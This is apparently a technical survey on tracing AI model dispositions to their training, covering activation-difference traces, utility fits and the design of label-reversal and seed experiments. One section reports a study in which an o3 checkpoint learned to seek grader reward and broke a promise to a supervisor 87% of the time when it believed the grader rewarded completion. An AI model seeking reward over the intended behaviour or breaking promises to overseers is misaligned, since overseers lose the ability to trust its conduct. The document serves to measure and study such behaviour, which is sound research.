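An evaluator who can see inside the original and fine-tuned versions of a model can compare their activations, the numbers each layer computes while processing text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does this for 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. The method runs both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, takes the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens, and averages these differences over the samples.

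The average difference in activations is informative about the fine-tuning, even though the web text is unrelated to it. One technique translates the difference into words, which included "stocks", "options" and "investments" for the model with financial training. Another adds a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it writes. With this addition, the financial model wrote about tripling risk to increase returns when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

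Such a trace can reveal a model's disposition without describing the texts it was trained on. One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats by training on sequences of numbers. Its trace pointed to "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", none of which appeared in those sequences. An evaluator who read the trace as a record of the training data would have looked for nonexistent documents about cats.

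Traces of this kind cannot yet distinguish the effects of the data from those of the objective. The experiments vary what the models learned but do not train copies on the same data with different losses, so it is not known what trace a link function or a weak anchor would leave. Ordinary preference data may also leave much fainter traces. The paper attributes the strong traces to overfitting on examples that all share one theme, and mixing unrelated pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed them. Preference datasets cover many subjects, and the two answers in a pair usually share a subject, so even a clear trace of the subject might not show which answer won. The paper also warns against assuming that its results carry over to broad chat training.

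### Does the model value what was rewarded, or the reward?

Checkpoints saved during training can show when a disposition appeared, as they did for sycophancy and loss of variety in Olmo 3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses them for the harder problem of telling whether a model has learned the rewarded behavior itself or learned to seek reward. Suppose a grader, the automated process that scores answers in reinforcement learning, consistently rewards honest reports. One model might become honest, while another might learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. The two behave identically in training. Reversing the reward and training again would not separate them either, since both would probably become dishonest.

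A team from Apollo Research and OpenAI separates learned values from artifacts of the training objective by changing what a model believes about its grader. They take two copies of a checkpoint and fine-tune each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and internal memos. One copy's documents say that the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another, and the other copy's documents say the reverse. The documents describe only these preferences and never show a model acting on them, so the copies cannot learn the behaviour by imitation. This requires some new training, but it does not repeat the run that produced the model.

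If $f$ is one of the two coding styles, the possible results are:

| What guides the model | Grader wants $f$, users do not | Users want $f$, grader does not | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learned taste for $f$ | Writes $f$ | Writes $f$ | Zero |
| What users want | Avoids $f$ | Writes $f$ | Negative |
| What the grader rewards | Writes $f$ | Avoids $f$ | Positive |

The gap is the difference between the two copies' log-odds of writing $f$. Setting the grader against someone else is essential. In early trials, the team taught models about one party at a time, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style after reading that European law required it, reasoning that the leadership would want to comply. A model that serves users might likewise adopt the grader's style because it infers that users share the grader's taste.

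Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They used neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run in all three comparisons. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. A general improvement in learning from documents would have widened those gaps too.

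They then tested honesty, using documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. In the task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish only by breaking that promise. The late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Testing the late checkpoint under only one of these beliefs would have made it look either honest or dishonest, depending on the belief.

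To check the method, the team trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four evaluations the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The team attributes this to weak training, because the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well. That is plausible, but an evaluator who did not know how the model was trained would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the sign of the gap. Changes in the gap are more reliable, and this version's gap changed in the right direction.

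A gap of zero is also hard to interpret, because the team had to revise the documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked, and models sometimes failed to recall the documents during complex tasks. The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from one run of one model. In the comments on *Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the researchers say the approach could probably measure sycophancy too, though they have not tried it. They also say that more capable models may start to notice that the documents are false.

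### When answers are all there is

Users of a commercial model usually see only its answers. An evaluator needs a choice model to turn those answers into a measure of values, just as a developer needs one to turn judges' choices into scores. The choice model's assumptions can then look like properties of the language model.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and told them to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would come out as indifferent. They then fitted a Thurstone model in which each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and its own spread $\sigma$:

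$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(d/s), \quad \text{where } d = \mu_x - \mu_y \text{ and } s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge with scale. Their accuracy measure counts only whether the utilities predict the more frequent choice, and that prediction depends on the order of the utilities, not on the link function. High accuracy is therefore evidence that the ranking is consistent, but not that the normal curve is the right link function.

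Some of the paper's most striking results depend on distances between utilities. The paper calculates "exchange rates" by fitting a curve $U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$ to the utility of saving $N$ lives in country $X$. It reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Suppose both countries have the same slope $a$ and every spread is 1. At a ten-to-one rate, the model would pick one Japanese life over one American life 95% of the time if $a = 1$, but only 63% of the time if $a = 0.2$. The same exchange rate can therefore reflect a strong preference, or a weak one combined with little sensitivity to the number of lives. Refitting the same answers with another link would require no new data and would show how much the rates depend on the normal curve.

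The question format also affects a model's answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "No preference" every time. When they removed the midpoint, its answers again ranked the countries. They also gave opinion surveys to five models. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of the option's text, often shifted the answers by more than human answers typically differ between countries.

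Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Their utilities for GPT-4o stayed highly correlated when they asked in seven languages, changed the wording or option labels, or put the question after a long software task. But all these variants still forced a choice, so they do not show how forcing affects the answers. They also note that a model may deny favouring any country when asked outright, which suggests another reading of Khan and colleagues' result. Training may have taught GPT-4o to declare all lives equal, and the forced choice may reveal a preference that the declaration hides. In support of this reading, the largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time in free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a fire.

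Both results can be correct. GPT-4o tends to rank countries when it must choose and to decline when it is allowed to, and anyone making a claim about its values should say which tendency the claim rests on. Khan and colleagues themselves say that such evaluations are not "fundamentally invalid", and they averaged ratings instead of computing exchange rates. Attribution can go wrong when the models being compared treat the format differently. If preference training taught a model to use the neutral option, a survey with a midpoint would show its bias disappearing, while a survey without one might show no change.

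### Are repeated answers a measure of strength?

Evaluators often estimate how strongly a model prefers something by asking the same question many times. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which also uses a Thurstone model, showed a language model each of 10,296 pairs of scenarios ten times and used the share of times it chose a scenario as the probability that it prefers that scenario to the other.

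Tuned models tend to repeat one answer, which casts doubt on estimates of preference strength based on choice rates. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that GPT-4o, told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, answered A in all 200 calls. When it played a survey respondent with a fixed description, it gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57% of the combinations of description and question tested. A weak preference can therefore produce a near-certain choice and inflate the estimated utility gap. Under a normal curve, a 98% choice rate implies a gap about four times as large as a 70% rate does.

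The problem also gets worse during training. In the OLMo 2 family, the average distance between the requested and actual proportions was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an evaluator measured a preference by repeating the same questions at each stage, an unchanged preference might seem to strengthen each time. The evaluator might then attribute the change to the preference data, when the model had only become more repetitive.

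One reply is that the repetition is real behaviour. A user who asks once gets the dominant answer, so the share of choices correctly describes what users will see. But it is a mistake to convert that share into a strength of preference and compare it between models that repeat themselves to different degrees.

Asking the model to state the whole distribution in a single call gives much more accurate proportions. On 100 opinion questions, the distance to real survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.22. This helps researchers predict what people think, but it does not solve the evaluator's problem, because a model can accurately describe how Americans divide on immigration and still take one side whenever it is asked for its own view.

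## How should an attribution experiment be designed and read?

An evaluator who can retrain a model can change one part of the training setup and measure how the disposition changes. Many of the comparisons described so far changed several parts at once, such as the loss and the learning rate, or the loss and the texts. A planned experiment can avoid most of this confounding, and it can include control runs whose results the theory predicts.

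### Before the first run

To measure whether a model favors immigration, an evaluator must choose prompts, a sampling temperature, a classifier for the answers, and whether an answer may count as neutral. Someone who makes these choices after seeing results can easily settle on the version with the clearest effect, even with good intentions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) studies the false conclusions researchers can reach when they use a language model to label data and the outcome depends on the model, prompt or settings they picked.

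One answer is multiverse analysis, which repeats a study under every reasonable combination of choices. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps: list the decisions, find defensible alternatives, discard combinations that make no sense, and run the rest. In one of the paper's case studies, six decisions produced 144 combinations. Running that many is practical when each combination means reclassifying stored answers, but not when each one means training a model. Linde and colleagues recommend registering a small set of the most important combinations in advance, since picking them afterwards would reintroduce the problem. They also report the combinations that fail to run. In preference training, this would mean reporting the runs where the model ends up producing gibberish, because if a loss works only at certain settings, its apparent effects may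 come from those settings.

Shi and colleagues froze their criteria, analysis code and forecasts before training their robot model. One criterion was that the misplaced probability stay within five points of its original value when they used a finer set of simulations. This criterion failed because the probability fell by 4.9 points in one run and 6.2 in another, with margins of error that extended past five. Because they had fixed the criterion beforehand, readers can see that the effect is robust but not its exact size.

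### Crossing the ingredients

In a crossed design, the evaluator trains every starting model with every set of labels and every objective. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran a small version for SFT, which they call cross-tuning. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, three times on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as changing an answer when the same facts are framed differently.

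Models resembled those with the same pretraining more than those with the same dataset, the opposite of what we would expect if the datasets caused the biases. Grouping the models by pretrained model gave a silhouette score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by dataset and 0.014 for random groups. This score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer each model is to its own group than to the other, so even the grouping by pretrained model was loose. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, which may have widened the gap between them, but the pattern reappeared with Llama 2 and Mistral, which are more alike.

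A version for preference training could look like this, with the same texts throughout:

| Ingredient | Versions |
|---|---|
| Starting model | One that leans toward the stance, one that leans against it |
| Labels | Original, reversed, random |
| Objective | DPO, IPO, a pointwise loss |

These make 18 combinations, or 54 runs with three random seeds per combination. Every run contributes to several comparisons. For example, 18 runs use the original labels and 18 use the reversed ones, so the evaluator can estimate the average effect of reversing the labels across objectives and starting models.

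### How many seeds?

The seed controls the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), changing only the seed made a small fine-tuned Llama model's harmfulness score range from 0.73 to 0.82. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) judges every other effect against a baseline of reruns that differ only in their seed. In that study, variation between training runs was about twice the sampling variation that researchers usually report. Many studies have no such baseline. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) cites a review of 85 language-processing papers in which 24 used a single fixed seed.

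If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the effect to detect, the number of runs needed in each condition is about

$$n \approx 15.7\,\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\Big)^2$$

for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a $\sigma$ of about five percentage points in reinforcement learning. Detecting a five-point effect then takes 16 runs per condition, a three-point effect takes 44, and a two-point effect takes 99. The formula needs the spread between complete runs, and the spread between prompts or between checkpoints of one run is no substitute.

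With the same $\sigma$, the 54-run design could detect an average label effect of about five points. An interaction, such as labels mattering more under DPO than under IPO, would have to reach about 11 points to be detected. It is a difference between two differences, so its estimate combines the noise of four averages, each taken over only six runs.

Experiments also need a check that changing the seed changes the run. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports a bug that kept the seed from reaching the data-shuffling code. DPO scored exactly 51.18% under three seeds because the runs were identical. After the fix, DPO's standard deviation was 2.0 points and IPO's was 0.2, so objectives can differ in how much their scores vary across seeds.

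A pooled score can hide this variation. In *CaveBench* (2026), two SimPO runs both scored 57.2% overall. Two KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, but the gap was wider on problems with four events, where they scored 35.0% and 41.5%. An evaluator studying 11 political topics should look at the variation within each topic as well as the average.

Measurement also adds noise. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) asked fixed models the same questions repeatedly, and the answers to 5–12% of prompts switched between refusal and compliance even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick its most likely token. Some of this switching came from the language model that judged the answers. If a judge makes the same error every time, more training runs will not correct it.

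### Matching runs across losses

The same $\beta$ means different things in different losses. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight losses on Llama 3.1 8B, the best $\beta$ was 0.0003 for Cal-DPO, 0.003 for DPO and 1.0 for SimPO. DPO's best $\beta$ also varied between setups, and was 0.05 for a smaller model on a summarisation task.

An evaluator comparing two training objectives also needs to be careful about the learning rate, because results at a single rate may reflect how well that rate suits each objective. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) repeated a comparison of optimisers and found that conclusions about which was better depended heavily on the learning rate.

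It is better to match runs on how training changed the model. One measure is the KL divergence from the starting model, averaged over held-out prompts. Another is training-pair accuracy, the share of training pairs in which the preferred answer has gained more probability than the rejected answer, relative to the starting model. But divergence can come mostly from longer answers while the model's stances barely change, and accuracy doesn't measure how large the gains are. Gorbatovski and colleagues plot quality against divergence over a range of settings, so their comparison doesn't depend on one matching point. The same plot with a stance on the vertical axis would suit an attribution study.

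Two losses can still behave differently after matching. For example, DPO and IPO can move a model equally far on a question where judges are divided, but different distances on one where judges nearly agree. That remaining difference comes from the link function, whose effect the evaluator wants to isolate.

Matching can also hide a real effect. If a developer's objective produces a strong stance because it moves the model far from its starting point, comparing models at equal distance removes the difference that caused the stance. The evaluator should therefore report the effect at the developer's own settings as well as at the matched distance.

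### Reversing the labels

The most informative control keeps the texts and swaps the winner and loser in every pair. Let $L_0$ be the starting model's log-odds of giving A instead of B, and let $\Delta$ be the score gap fitted to the labels. Reversing the labels turns a win rate of $p$ into $1-p$, and with any symmetric link function this turns $\Delta$ into $-\Delta$. If $c$ stands for any shift that is the same in both runs, the log-odds formula for the KL anchor gives

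$$L_{\text{original}} = L_0 + c + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}, \qquad L_{\text{reversed}} = L_0 + c - \frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

Subtracting and adding the two results separates the parts:

$$\frac{\Delta}{\beta} = \frac{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{reversed}}}{2}, \qquad c = \frac{L_{\text{original}} + L_{\text{reversed}}}{2} - L_0$$

At the exact optimum for two answers, $c$ is zero. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of any shift caused by which answer won, so a shift that keeps its sign has another cause. Bhatia and colleagues measured such a shift under DPO, where neutrality on immigration fell by 0.51 with one labelling and by 0.40 with the other.

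Several things can make $c$ differ from zero, and some of them still involve the labels. When A and B are stances that cover many answers, the evaluator has to consider how uneven the scores within each stance are. If the scores are normally distributed with variances $v_A$ and $v_B$, the exact solution gives

$$c = \frac{v_A - v_B}{2\beta^2}$$

Reversing the labels turns the worst answers into the best ones, so the stance with more uneven answers gains whether or not the labels are reversed. This effect multiplied the odds of support by 3.6 in the earlier example with $\beta = 0.25$.

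Stopping early can also break the symmetry. When DPO trains a separate adjustable score for each answer, the original and reversed labels produce equal and opposite changes at every step. Reinforcement learning does not, because it learns from the model's own samples. Suppose a model starts at 90% A and follows the exact gradient of the KL-anchored objective with $\beta = 1$. By the time the original 70–30 labels have raised its log-odds by 0.40, reversed labels would have lowered them by 0.52. The increase is smaller because the model samples B less often as A approaches 100%, which slows learning. In a network with shared weights, even DPO's two runs mirror each other only while the changes are small.

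With an asymmetric loss, reversing the labels may not change the sign of the shift. In the earlier KTO example, a heavy weight on bad ratings made training suppress an answer with 60% approval. Reversing the ratings lowers approval to 40%, so training suppresses the answer even more. The reversal changes only the size of the shift here, because the weights determine its direction.

If the preferred responses were better written, reversing the preference pairs also teaches the model to prefer worse writing. An evaluator studying a stance can reverse only the pairs whose responses differ in stance but are similar in quality.

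### Points or log-odds?

Suppose judges prefer A by 70 to 30 and $\beta = 1$, so $\Delta/\beta$ is 0.85. Reversing the labels has these effects on two starting models:

| Starting model gives A | Original labels | Reversed labels | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 30% | 40 | 1.69 |
| 90% | 95.5% | 79.4% | 16 | 1.69 |

The labels have an identical effect on both models in log-odds, but in percentage points the effect looks two and a half times as large for the first model. Both rows use the same data and objective, and the difference in points comes entirely from where each model started.

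Measuring in percentage points can also create a false positive in the reversal test. The second model rises by 5.5 points with the original labels and falls by 10.6 with the reversed ones. The average of the two results is 87.4%, which looks like a shift of −2.6 points that does not depend on the labels, but that shift is zero in log-odds.

The right scale is percentage points for describing what users will see and log-odds for comparing causes across starting models. But log-odds become unreliable near 0% and 100%. Moving from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, more than the whole effect in the table, yet a few hundred sampled answers are too few to detect the change. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can compute the probabilities of fixed answers instead of counting samples.

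### Random labels

Replacing the labels with coin tosses removes all information about what judges preferred. If the model's disposition still shifts in a consistent direction, the texts or the objective caused the shift. A large network can memorise random labels, so the evaluator should repeat the run with several sets of them. Shifts caused by memorising the labels will vary from set to set.

A cleaner version includes every pair twice, once with each answer as the winner. With DPO or IPO, the two gradients then cancel exactly at the start, so the model does not change. SimPO's loss, however, is lowest when both answers have the same average log-probability per token. If A and B are equally long and the model gives A 90% of the time, SimPO therefore pulls it toward an even split, although the labels favour neither answer. An added SFT term makes both answers more likely and everything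 else less likely, including neutral replies that the pairs don't contain.

The reversed and random runs are most useful together:

| With reversed labels, the shift | With random labels, the shift | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Changes sign | Disappears | Judges' preference between the stances |
| Keeps its sign | Remains | The texts or the objective |
| Keeps its sign | Disappears | Something else in the labels, such as uneven scores within a stance |
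| Changes sign but not size for size | Partly remains | Both the labels and the texts or objective |

The evaluator has to change either the texts or the objective to separate their effects in the second and fourth rows. Adding neutral answers to the pairs changes the texts, and switching from SimPO to DPO changes the objective.

### Sweeping β

The log-odds formula predicts that a plot of log-odds against $1/\beta$ is a straight line that starts at $L_0$, the starting model's own log-odds, and has slope $\Delta$. The slope is 0.85 for the 70–30 panel. It should be −0.85 with reversed labels and zero with balanced random labels.

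If the line extrapolates to a point other than $L_0$, something that the anchor does not control moved the model, such as drift from continued training. If the line curves upward, the cause may be uneven scores within the stances, since their contribution grows with $1/\beta^2$. A line that flattens or turns back at small $\beta$ suggests that training stopped before the optimum.

The prediction is easiest to check where the model still gives both answers fairly often. A neutral model trained on the 70–30 labels gives the majority answer more than 95% of the time when $\beta$ is below about 0.29, and most developers use values well below that. At those values, the evaluator would again need the model's probabilities instead of a count of samples.

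Sweeping $\beta$ alone gives weak evidence about the source of a disposition, because $\beta$ rescales whatever the reward scores contain. A bias that the reward model inherited from its base model would produce an equally straight line.

### Why one percentage can mislead

Summarising a crossed experiment with a single share, such as "the data account for 70% of the disposition", can mislead when the factors interact. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example with three yes-or-no decisions. Changing either of the first two always shifts the result by five points, but the direction depends on how the other is set. Changing the third always shifts the result by four points in the same direction. A standard regression gives the first two decisions an importance of zero and ranks the third highest.

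The main effect of a decision is how much the result varies with it after averaging over all the other decisions. The total effect is how much the result varies with that decision while the others are held fixed, averaged over the settings of the others. The total effect therefore includes interactions, which the main effect leaves out.

Labels and $\beta$ interact strongly because the formula divides the labels' log-odds by $\beta$. Suppose an evaluator trains a neutral model with the original and reversed 70–30 labels at two values of $\beta$. The table gives each ingredient's share of the variance in the model's log-odds.

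| Values of β tried | Labels, main effect | Labels, total effect | β, main effect | β, total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| 1 and 0.25 | 74% | 100% | 0% | 26% |
| 1 and 0.1 | 60% | 100% | 0% | 40% |

The main effect of $\beta$ is zero because a weaker anchor moves the model further toward A with one set of labels and further toward B with the other. Main effects alone would suggest that the anchor has no influence, even though lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.25 takes the model from 70% to 96.7%. The labels' share falls from 90% to 60% as the evaluator tries a wider range of $\beta$, even though the judges and the model stay the same.

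Reporting each effect in its own units, with its conditions, is safer. For example, reversing the labels moves the log-odds by 1.69 at $\beta = 1$ and by 6.78 at $\beta = 0.25$. Some settings exist only in some runs. SimPO, for instance, has no reference model, so replacing the reference model has no defined effect on its loss. Rewolinski and colleagues compute a decision's importance only over the cases where it applies, and report what proportion of cases those are.

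### When the model writes its own training data

The crossed design assumes that the evaluator can change the objective without changing the texts. PPO, GRPO and online versions of DPO break this assumption, because the model being trained generates the answers it is trained on. Changing the objective changes the model, which then generates different answers.

The data can diverge after one round of training. Suppose a developer trains two copies of a neutral model on the 70–30 panel's choices, one with $\beta = 1$ and one with $\beta = 0.25$, and then draws two answers per prompt from each copy for a second round. The first copy gives A 70% of the time, so 42% of its pairs contain one A and one B. The second gives A 96.7% of the time, so only about 6% of its pairs contain both, and it gets less than a sixth as many comparisons on the question. Any difference between the copies after the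 second round reflects both the anchor and the data it produced.

The choice of pairs can matter even when the judge and the objective stay the same. Shi and colleagues varied how much their comparisons concentrated on outcomes to which the starting model already assigned high probability. The Bradley–Terry loss misplaced a similar amount of probability each time, but the effect on decisions varied. When almost all candidates came from the model's own predictions, it yielded 6 to 7 points less utility per decision than the loss that used the judge's rule. The gap was about 2 to 3 points when at least half the candidates came from a uniform draw.

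One partial solution is to save every answer and score from each run and then swap them between the objectives. With two objectives, the evaluator would train four models: each objective on the answers from its own run, and each on the answers from the other's. If the disposition depends on which answers the model was trained on, the objective acted mainly through the data it generated. If it depends on which objective was used, the effect is more direct. A method designed to learn from its own current answers may behave differently on stored ones, so the evaluator should also replay each run's own answers from storage to measure how much replay itself changes the result.

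If no exchange is possible, the evaluator can treat the objective and its generated data as one ingredient. Rewolinski and colleagues recommend merging decisions in this way when one fully determines the other. The evaluator still learns what would happen if the developer switched objectives, which may be all the developer needs to know.

### Several stages and large models

When reinforcement learning follows DPO, each stage contributes to the final log-odds. If both reach their optimum and each uses the previous model as its reference, the contributions add up:

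$$L_{\text{final}} = L_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\Delta_1}{\beta_1} + \frac{\Delta_2}{\beta_2}$$

It also follows that the gap between a model trained on the original DPO labels and one trained on reversed labels should stay the same through the later stage. To test this, the evaluator runs the later stage unchanged on both models and measures the gap after each stage. If the gap shrinks, the later stage overwrote part of what DPO taught, and if it grows, the later stage amplified it. But when the later stage trains each model on its own answers, the two models also see different data, which could explain a change in the gap.

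Most of this would take too much compute for the largest models. A developer of a frontier model might be able to do one reversed run but not 18. Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 651 GPU-days on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each of their runs took three to six hours on eight GPUs, or one to two GPU-days, so the 54-run design would take 54 to 108 GPU-days at that scale, not including any search for matched settings.

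Results from small models, the obvious substitutes for large ones, may not carry over. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, SFT and DPO both had 33.97% accuracy at 0.5 billion parameters. SFT led by 54.7% to 51.2% at 1.5 billion, and DPO led by 83.9% to 76.4% at 7 billion. Because of the seed bug, each figure effectively comes from a single run. SFT's lead at 1.5 billion is less than twice the standard deviation between seeds later measured for DPO at that size, so it could be noise, but DPO's lead at 7 billion is harder to explain as noise.

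A reasonable compromise is to run the full design on small models of two or three sizes and check whether each effect keeps its sign and how its magnitude changes in log-odds. The evaluator can then use the large-model budget for the one contrast that would most change the conclusion, usually the reversed labels. A single pair of large runs can reveal a shift as big as the 40 points in the worked example, but it can't establish a difference of a few points between two objectives. The spread between seeds in small models is only a rough guide to the spread in large ones.
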